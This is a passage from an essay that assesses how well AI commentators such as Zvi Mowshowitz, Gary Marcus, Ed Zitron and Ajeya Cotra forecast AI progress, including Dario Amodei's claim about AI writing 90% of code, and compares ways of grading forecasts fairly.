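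Mowshowitz's lesson from both the video and image questions is to know your judge and the exact criteria. This is good advice for making mana, but it also means that his results on these questions are weaker evidence of how well he foresaw AI than the M200 or the M153 might suggest.

He made another AI forecast that year without betting on it. Asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise over 2023, he gave the probability implied by the basic math plus 1%, because he couldn't tell whether AI would help or hurt established companies. The index rose. In his review he wrote that he had been wrong, that the effect of AI on those companies had been "pretty damn obvious," and that he should have added a few percent. He may be right, but one year of share prices can't show it. Raising a forecast from 71% to 73% improves the log score by less than 0.03 if the event happens. His view that the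 effect was obvious may also reflect hindsight, since he wrote the review after the market had risen.

### Ninety percent of the code

Mowshowitz chooses which of his old forecasts to revisit, because his newsletter has no list of contest questions and no outside judge. In September 2025 he revisited one about AI writing code.

He had been commenting on a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that within a year "we may be in a world" where it wrote practically everything. Mowshowitz left out the "may" in issue 107 of his weekly AI series, where he reported the forecast as a claim that AI *will* be writing 90% of the code in six months and almost all of it in twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025),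 a post from an AI safety research group, notes that people often misread Amodei this way.

Mowshowitz expected a lot of progress very soon but wrote that he "would still take the other side of that bet." He added that he didn't see what Anthropic gained from so much hype unless Amodei believed it.

As the six months ran out, he quoted this passage and graded it. He called Amodei's forecast definitively false. By his figures, AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. He argued that the models hadn't been ready, and that even if they had been, people don't adopt new technology that quickly. His bet was right, but he thought it had been an easy call, and he marked himself down overall "for hedging too much and not expressing the proper level of skepticism."

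This is the most distinctive example of Mowshowitz's method, because he recorded a failure where a count of hits and misses would record a success. But he had never given a probability, so it's impossible to say how large the failure was. Someone who takes the other side of a forecast like Amodei's might give it a 40% chance of coming true, or a 5% chance. If the forecast fails, the 40% estimate gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the 5% estimate gets 0.0025. "Hedging too much" is a reasonable criticism of the 40% estimate but makes no sense for the 5% one.

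Redwood Research's post shows how numerical forecasts can be scored. Its author assumed that Amodei's median estimate for AI writing 90% of code was about four and a half months, which would make it around 65% likely within six months and a miss 35% likely. The author had predicted a miss, and guessed that a full forecast would have earned a little over one bit of credit against Amodei's. One bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened, which would take a 70% forecast on the simple question of whether Amodei would miss. This calculation needs probabilities, so nobody can do it for Mowshowitz.

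His correction also has the same weakness as his verdicts on 2021, because the forecast he wishes he had made is closer to what happened. The correction is easier to defend, though, because it was common knowledge in March 2025 that companies adopt new tools slowly, and at least one other person had used the information available then to predict a miss.

### Which code?

Mowshowitz graded the forecast as a claim about all code. Redwood Research read it more generously, as a claim about code at Anthropic, and checked it in October 2025 using Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. The forecast was still false on the usual measure, AI's share of the lines merged into the company's shared code, which Redwood Research put at about 50% across Anthropic and around 90% on a minority of teams. If one also counts all other code that was at all useful, including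 scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, which would make the forecast look roughly true.

It is also unclear how much engineering work AI has taken over when it writes a given share of the code. The Redwood Research author guessed that even at 90%, engineers would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of code that isn't worth much. A commenter would have been surprised by less than a fourfold gain, because developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge.

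Amodei defended the forecast in September 2025, saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic and that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams, "not uniformly." Redwood Research was more concerned about Amodei's defense of the forecast than about the failed forecast, since a company that wants the public to trust its warnings ought to say plainly when its forecasts fail.

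Amodei later made a better argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Summify, which publishes summaries of recorded talks, he distinguished between AI writing 90% of the code, writing all of it, and doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish. These are different milestones, and anyone who thought the forecast meant that engineers would lose their jobs had misunderstood it. But the distinction doesn't make the original deadline right, because Redwood Research had tested the easiest of the three.

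By the following spring the forecast looked much less foolish. The technology blog Daring Fireball had planned to revisit it on its anniversary, expecting it to look ridiculous, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged on 13 March that AI may well have been generating 90% of new lines of code by then, and probably more. People were using AI to build apps and services that nobody would have written before, which raised the total, though they hadn't necessarily stopped writing code themselves. This was an informed guess, not a measurement, but it fits Redwood Research's expectation that a reasonable version of the forecast would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it.

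If that's right, Amodei missed by months, and Mowshowitz was too hard on himself. He won the bet, since the deadline passed long before the event. But something that happens half a year late probably had a fair chance of happening on time, so the hedging he regretted in September 2025 looks more sensible now than it did to him then. He had also told readers to put less weight on Anthropic's projections, mainly where they depend on how fast people adopt AI. According to Daring Fireball, people then adopted it very quickly.

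### Verdicts in passing

At the end of December 2025, Mowshowitz published a review of the year in a different format from the contest reviews and the September correction. He goes through the AI news and his own writing month by month, occasionally noting how a judgment held up, but he doesn't list his forecasts or give a score.

He rates his past judgments favorably. When OpenAI launched a social network for videos made with its Sora generator, he compared it to Google+ and Clubhouse, two social apps that faded after early excitement, and he now writes, "Call looks good." In March he called Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the new state of the art, and he thinks this was correct at the time, although later versions were worse. He also calls his skeptical coverage of the AI agent Manus a great example of dismissing hype, and notes that its makers have since sold the company to Meta. The sale is odd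 support for his skepticism, since many startup founders would be very happy to sell to Meta.

In the review, he criticizes himself for writing too much about passing news and never finishing a planned book review. He also says that his readership had stopped growing and that he is still deeply confused about AI consciousness. But he doesn't mark any forecast as wrong or mention again the points he docked himself over Amodei.

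He was summing up a year, and none of this is dishonest. But someone who got only half of twenty calls right would still have about ten good ones to choose from, and could have written much the same summary as someone who made only good calls. Alexander's yearly list prevents this kind of selection because it is already set when the year begins, so it includes the predictions that turn out wrong. Mowshowitz's contest reviews also prevent it, because somebody else chose the questions.

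### His 2025 forecasts, a year on

In the same review, Mowshowitz wrote that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, would "make big leaps in 2026, and not only for coding." He also wrote that AI would likely be a major topic in the midterm elections. He didn't expect "full High Weirdness" that year, but didn't entirely rule it out.

The forecast about the elections is the easiest to grade, and it was right. It was also fairly safe when he made it. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, was already running for Congress, and a super PAC backed by the AI industry had named him its first target. Mowshowitz gave no probability beyond "likely," so it's hard to say how much credit he deserves.

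He was right about agents too, at least for coding. The group METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do, measured in the time a human expert would need. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by a METR employee, forecast how long those software tasks would get during 2026, and by early March the forecast was clearly too low. Outside coding, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, which led the blogger to reconsider a prediction that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal.

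The METR employee's forecast turned out less accurate than Mowshowitz's, but it was much more useful because it was specific enough for its author to see within two months that it was wrong, and in which direction. Mowshowitz's prediction of "big leaps" would have fit both this year and a much slower one.

"High Weirdness" is too vague to grade. Mowshowitz uses it for a world that AI has changed beyond recognition, but he never says what would count. A mathematician who has watched AI prove dozens of theorems might reasonably say that it arrived in 2026, while someone whose job and neighborhood look the same as last year wouldn't.

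The forecast that should worry Mowshowitz most is in the September post. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that things were on track for "powerful AI," which could be built by the end of 2026 and run in many copies in 2027. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines the term as, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Mowshowitz wrote that he "would be very surprised to see it go down that fast," though he didn't rule it out. He was also surprised that Clark hadn't become more cautious after Amodei's earlier projections fell short.

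With less than a month of 2026 left, the part about theorems has clearly come true. It is much less clear whether any system is that capable across most fields, and success in mathematics doesn't show that one is. Clark also said "buildable," which could be true of a system that no outsider has seen. Mowshowitz hasn't been proven wrong, but his doubts look weaker than they did when he wrote them. One of his reasons for them was a coding forecast that may have come true about six months late.

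## Does grading yourself in public earn trust?

Most commentators never go back to their old forecasts, and Scott Alexander thinks this lets the bad ones keep their audience. In early 2021, he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the current interest in forecasting grew out of exasperation with pundits around the time of the Iraq War. They had said that Saddam Hussein definitely had weapons of mass destruction, and they kept their authority even though he didn't. Some apologized, but the next week they were back to telling people what to believe. Alexander doesn't think one mistake should discredit a pundit for good, but he wants readers to be able to look up a win-loss record, which requires forecasts clear enough to check.

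The habit should also make the forecaster better. Econlib (2017) praised Alexander's yearly scoring, and a reader there explained how it could help. Alexander had been right more often than he expected at most confidence levels in 2016, so he should raise his confidence by five to ten percent. It's hard to see much learning in his later results, since he was underconfident again in 2019 and overconfident in 2020. In the reader contests, he climbed from the 54th percentile for 2022 to the 88th for 2023. But according to Astral Codex Ten, five of the fifteen top scorers of 2022 entered again, and they also averaged the 88th percentile. That a middling entrant could match the previous year's top scorers suggests that a single year's ranking depends a lot on luck.

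That leaves the benefit to readers, which depends on who picks the forecasts and who grades them.

### Seven out of seven

In March 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of large language models, posted seven predictions about AI. Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, judged all seven "pretty much right on the money," with a possible asterisk for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced but not released. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum Less Wrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction, asked which version fitted 2024 better, and gave credit from 0 to 1:

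| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Credit | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models arrived |
| Price wars | 1 | True enough |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Unclear, but leaning true |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest ever |
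| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Large profits, few winners |

That comes to 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought a fair grader might go as high as 4, but that 5 would be very hard to justify.

Marcus called this uncharitable. He said that almost everyone had expected GPT-5 and that his prediction had been a risky one. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving that year at 76%, so he has a point. But he had predicted "no massive advance" and put GPT-5 in parentheses, so readers disagreed about which part counted. One reader noted that seven to ten models had sounded like a lot in Marcus's circles but too few to people who followed chip production.

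Habryka's method also has a weakness, because somebody has to write the opposite prediction. As the opposite of "modest" adoption, he wrote that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest in US history. That leaves out adoption that is quick but not historic, which is how some readers would describe 2024.

Graders can disagree by much more than this. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86%, a figure from his own review. The blogger Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, puts the accuracy of the same predictions at 7%. Luu also made choices about what to grade. One reader was annoyed that Luu, in an earlier review, criticized futurists for being too certain but refused to grade anything hedged with "may."

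People who grade themselves can at least make their grading easy to dispute. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them in the next. It never edits their wording, and it publishes a reason for every verdict. It counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts since 2018, and rightly warns readers to treat the partials with suspicion. The latest batch had two hits, five partials and three misses, so its score is 20% if only hits count and 45% if each partial earns half a point.

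### Forecasts that can't fail

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* imagines a financial pundit who keeps warning that trouble is coming, adds that nobody can know when, and takes credit after every selloff. The post argues that to earn prestige as a forecaster, you need to record forecasts in advance, give probabilities, word the forecasts so that people can agree afterwards on whether they came true, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke. The post was partly about Eliezer Yudkowsky. A defender of his replied that almost nobody in the field tries to rely on forecasts instead of opinions. That's a good objection to singling him out, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

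Luu had this problem with a prediction by Ed Zitron, perhaps the most widely cited AI skeptic. Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse within 12 to 24 months or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user counted this as a failed prediction of collapse, but Luu left it out because any company that spends more than it earns will either raise more money or fail.

Some of Zitron's other forecasts were testable and turned out wrong. When Google aimed for 500 million Gemini users by the end of the year, he called the number "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired." Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron later wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time," and Luu noticed that he made fewer predictions with dates afterwards. Luu can't know that the misses caused the change, but if grading embarrasses people, those who do badly have a reason to become vague.

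Someone who wants to be honest can still leave himself a way out of a wrong prediction. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like," which he reviewed with the editor Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological camps, and he admitted that he had basically missed. Then he said the effect might be "exactly as big as I said it would be" without anyone realizing. That may be true, but then it's hard to say what would have counted against the forecast.

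Alexander suggests ending an article with the predictions it implies. After a post about antidepressants, for example, he listed which drugs he expected regulators to approve. He would also be happy for commentators to admit that they can't predict anything, as long as they then stopped writing as if they could.

### The calls people remember

Even clear forecasts give a false picture if people check only some of them. Luu couldn't tell whether the Reddit user had picked Zitron's predictions fairly, so Luu asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favor right or wrong predictions, read the linked posts, and dropped the unfalsifiable predictions. Luu didn't think the user had chosen especially bad ones, though some were among the more absurd-sounding. This method is better than picking predictions from memory, but it still relies on a chatbot to choose which ones to list.

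The researcher Jessica Taylor instead sets an email reminder for the due date whenever she sees a prediction, as *2023 in AI predictions* explains. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded twelve predictions about 2025, including one of her own, which she marked false because she had underestimated language models. She judged one of the twelve correct, one partly correct and ten wrong or probably wrong, mostly because the forecasters expected too much. The correct one was Marcus's prediction that no system would do more than four of the hard tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

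It would be easy to conclude that people overestimated AI in 2025. Taylor warns against this, since people who make striking predictions about next year tend to be people who expect striking progress. A survey that asked everyone the same questions gave quite a different picture. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 people, most of them recruited through the survey organizers' posts on X and newsletter:

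| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
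| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters mostly expected very rapid progress, and their forecasts were within about seven points on three of the five benchmarks. They underestimated progress on the other two, and they underestimated revenue by nearly half.

Forecasters can also prevent selective memory by writing down a fixed list of predictions in advance, which lets readers see the dull and embarrassing ones too. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) leaves his 2018 predictions untouched, typos included, and adds dated comments every year. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* takes a document its author wrote in January 2024 and grades every forecast in it for that year as correct, incorrect or unclear.

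### Admitting a mistake and making it again

Commentators who admit their mistakes look honest, and often are, but admitting a mistake doesn't make the next forecast any better. Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. In the same post he predicted, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but they kept rising.

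The biologist Paul Ehrlich is a more extreme case. In 1971 he said he would take even money that England wouldn't exist in 2000. He later granted that he would have lost, but added that England had all kinds of problems. Luu notes that in 2015 Ehrlich said his language about overpopulation would be even more apocalyptic today.

So it matters what the forecaster does after grading himself. Mowshowitz does change his methods, which is more than most people do, though not always for the better. After 2023 he decided to defer less to markets, and his biggest departures from them in 2024 turned out badly.

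### Who chose the questions?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes Planned Obsolescence, answered the same 2025 survey and then reviewed her answers. Her predictions were too high on nearly every benchmark, and she said she "completely bombed" the revenue question by predicting $17 billion. The survey was partly at fault because it gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion when the real one was probably $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to the better figure gives about $24 billion, which is closer but still too low.

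She came third out of 421, though her review makes her sound like a mediocre forecaster. Nearly everyone missed on revenue, and her miss was slightly smaller than the median. Neither she nor her readers could have told from her own answers how she compared with the others, however candidly she graded herself.

Readers can check her forecasts for 2026 just as easily. She put the three companies' combined revenue at $110 billion, with a 20% chance that it would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. She also gave about an 80% chance to each of ten statements about what AI would or wouldn't be able to do. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July AFP reported perfect scores for two AI systems. Another was that AI still wouldn't be able to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical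 computer science journal, which she has since reconsidered.

Kokotajlo's essay had no such list, so someone else made one. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) listed 35 claims from the essay about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The grader also rated how hard each claim had been to foresee, which few others do. But the grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. It was also not fully independent, because the grader changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

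| Forecasts | Who chose them | Who graded them | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2024 | Marcus | Marcus, then Habryka | Short claims, no probabilities |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | Its authors | Every verdict with a reason, no probabilities |
| Cotra, 2025 | Survey organizers | Survey organizers | Numbers, and a rank among 421 people |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 essay | An outside reader | The same reader | Scores for accuracy and difficulty |
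| Zitron | Luu, with ChatGPT | Luu | Verdicts and a critique of the reasoning |
| Mowshowitz, 2023 contest | Alexander | Alexander, then Mowshowitz on his reasoning | Bets, profits and reasons |
| Mowshowitz, AI newsletter | Mowshowitz | Mowshowitz | Reasons, rarely a probability |

Hit rates can't be used to rank these forecasters, because their questions weren't equally hard. Marcus got 100% by his own count, Mowshowitz made money in 71% of his 2023 markets, Kokotajlo was right on 54% of the claims, and the State of AI Report scores 48%. Suppose one person makes twenty predictions that everyone already considers 95% likely and gets nineteen right, as you'd expect from someone with no special insight. Another makes twenty predictions that the market puts at 20% and gets eight right. That is twice as many as you'd expect, and if the events are independent, someone would do that well by luck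 only about one time in thirty. The second person has a much better record, even with a hit rate of 40%.

The State of AI Report defends its record with a similar argument, saying that most of its calls are about unlikely events and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing." That's reasonable, but the report doesn't publish odds when it makes its predictions, so readers can't tell whether its 48% score is far better than chance or worse.

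Giving everyone the same questions would solve this, but Alexander sees a cost. He knows nothing about Apple's computer chips and doesn't write about them, and part of being a good pundit is knowing what to leave alone. He would rather compare pundits with a market on their own subjects. The blogger Matt Yglesias, for example, gave a 70% chance that Israel and Saudi Arabia would establish diplomatic relations in 2021, while the crowd on Metaculus said 38%. They didn't. One miss at 70% means little by itself, but it means more next to a crowd that was far more doubtful. (The crowd did have two extra months and could see his number.)

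### How Mowshowitz compares

The best outside evidence for Mowshowitz is still his 54th place in the 2022 contest, which put him at about the 89th percentile. The median superforecaster was at the 84th. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) roughly estimated that Yglesias was at the 46th percentile and Vox's forecasters at the 17th, based on the questions they had answered. Alexander wrote that he always loses to Mowshowitz.

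Alexander had praised him more strongly earlier, in a February 2021 passage preserved in Scene Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz*. He said that the same few bloggers had kept turning out to be right about Covid when the experts were wrong, and that Mowshowitz was the first who came to mind. He admitted that this was open to selection bias. Astral Codex Ten's *Journalism and Legible Expertise* counted Mowshowitz among the "illegibly smart people" writing on the pandemic, meaning people whose judgment isn't backed by a credential.

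Two months later, Mowshowitz made the Covid forecasts that he would later grade as lousy. He may still have deserved the praise, because seeing that a health agency is wrong today takes a different skill from predicting case counts in December. But a reader who trusted his December numbers because of his reputation would have done badly, as he showed in his own later review.

Most criticism has been about how to measure him. Marks shared Alexander's doubts about comparing the two of them directly, and suggested instead comparing Mowshowitz with others who had started from the same list. No outsider seems to have gone through his AI forecasts the way Luu went through Zitron's.

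Mowshowitz's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be hard to grade. Taylor's list gives his median date as 2031 for "a typical AGI definition," and he adds that he'd have no right to be surprised if it came in 2028 or took a good while longer. This may well be an honest description of what he believes, but almost no outcome would count against it, and he doesn't say which definition he means. On the same list, the AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and defines it as AI that can replace people, for less money, in most jobs once you weight the jobs by power. That will also be hard to judge, but it will count against his forecast if no such AI exists by then.

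Mowshowitz explains his reasoning more fully than almost anyone in the table, and he names errors that a count of hits would miss. He lacks a complete list of AI predictions with numbers, but he could make one by answering the survey that Cotra took. It has eleven questions, and the organizers have run it again for 2026. A good result would show that he can predict benchmarks and revenue a year ahead, but it would be weak evidence that he can predict 2031. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as people who thought it would take longer.
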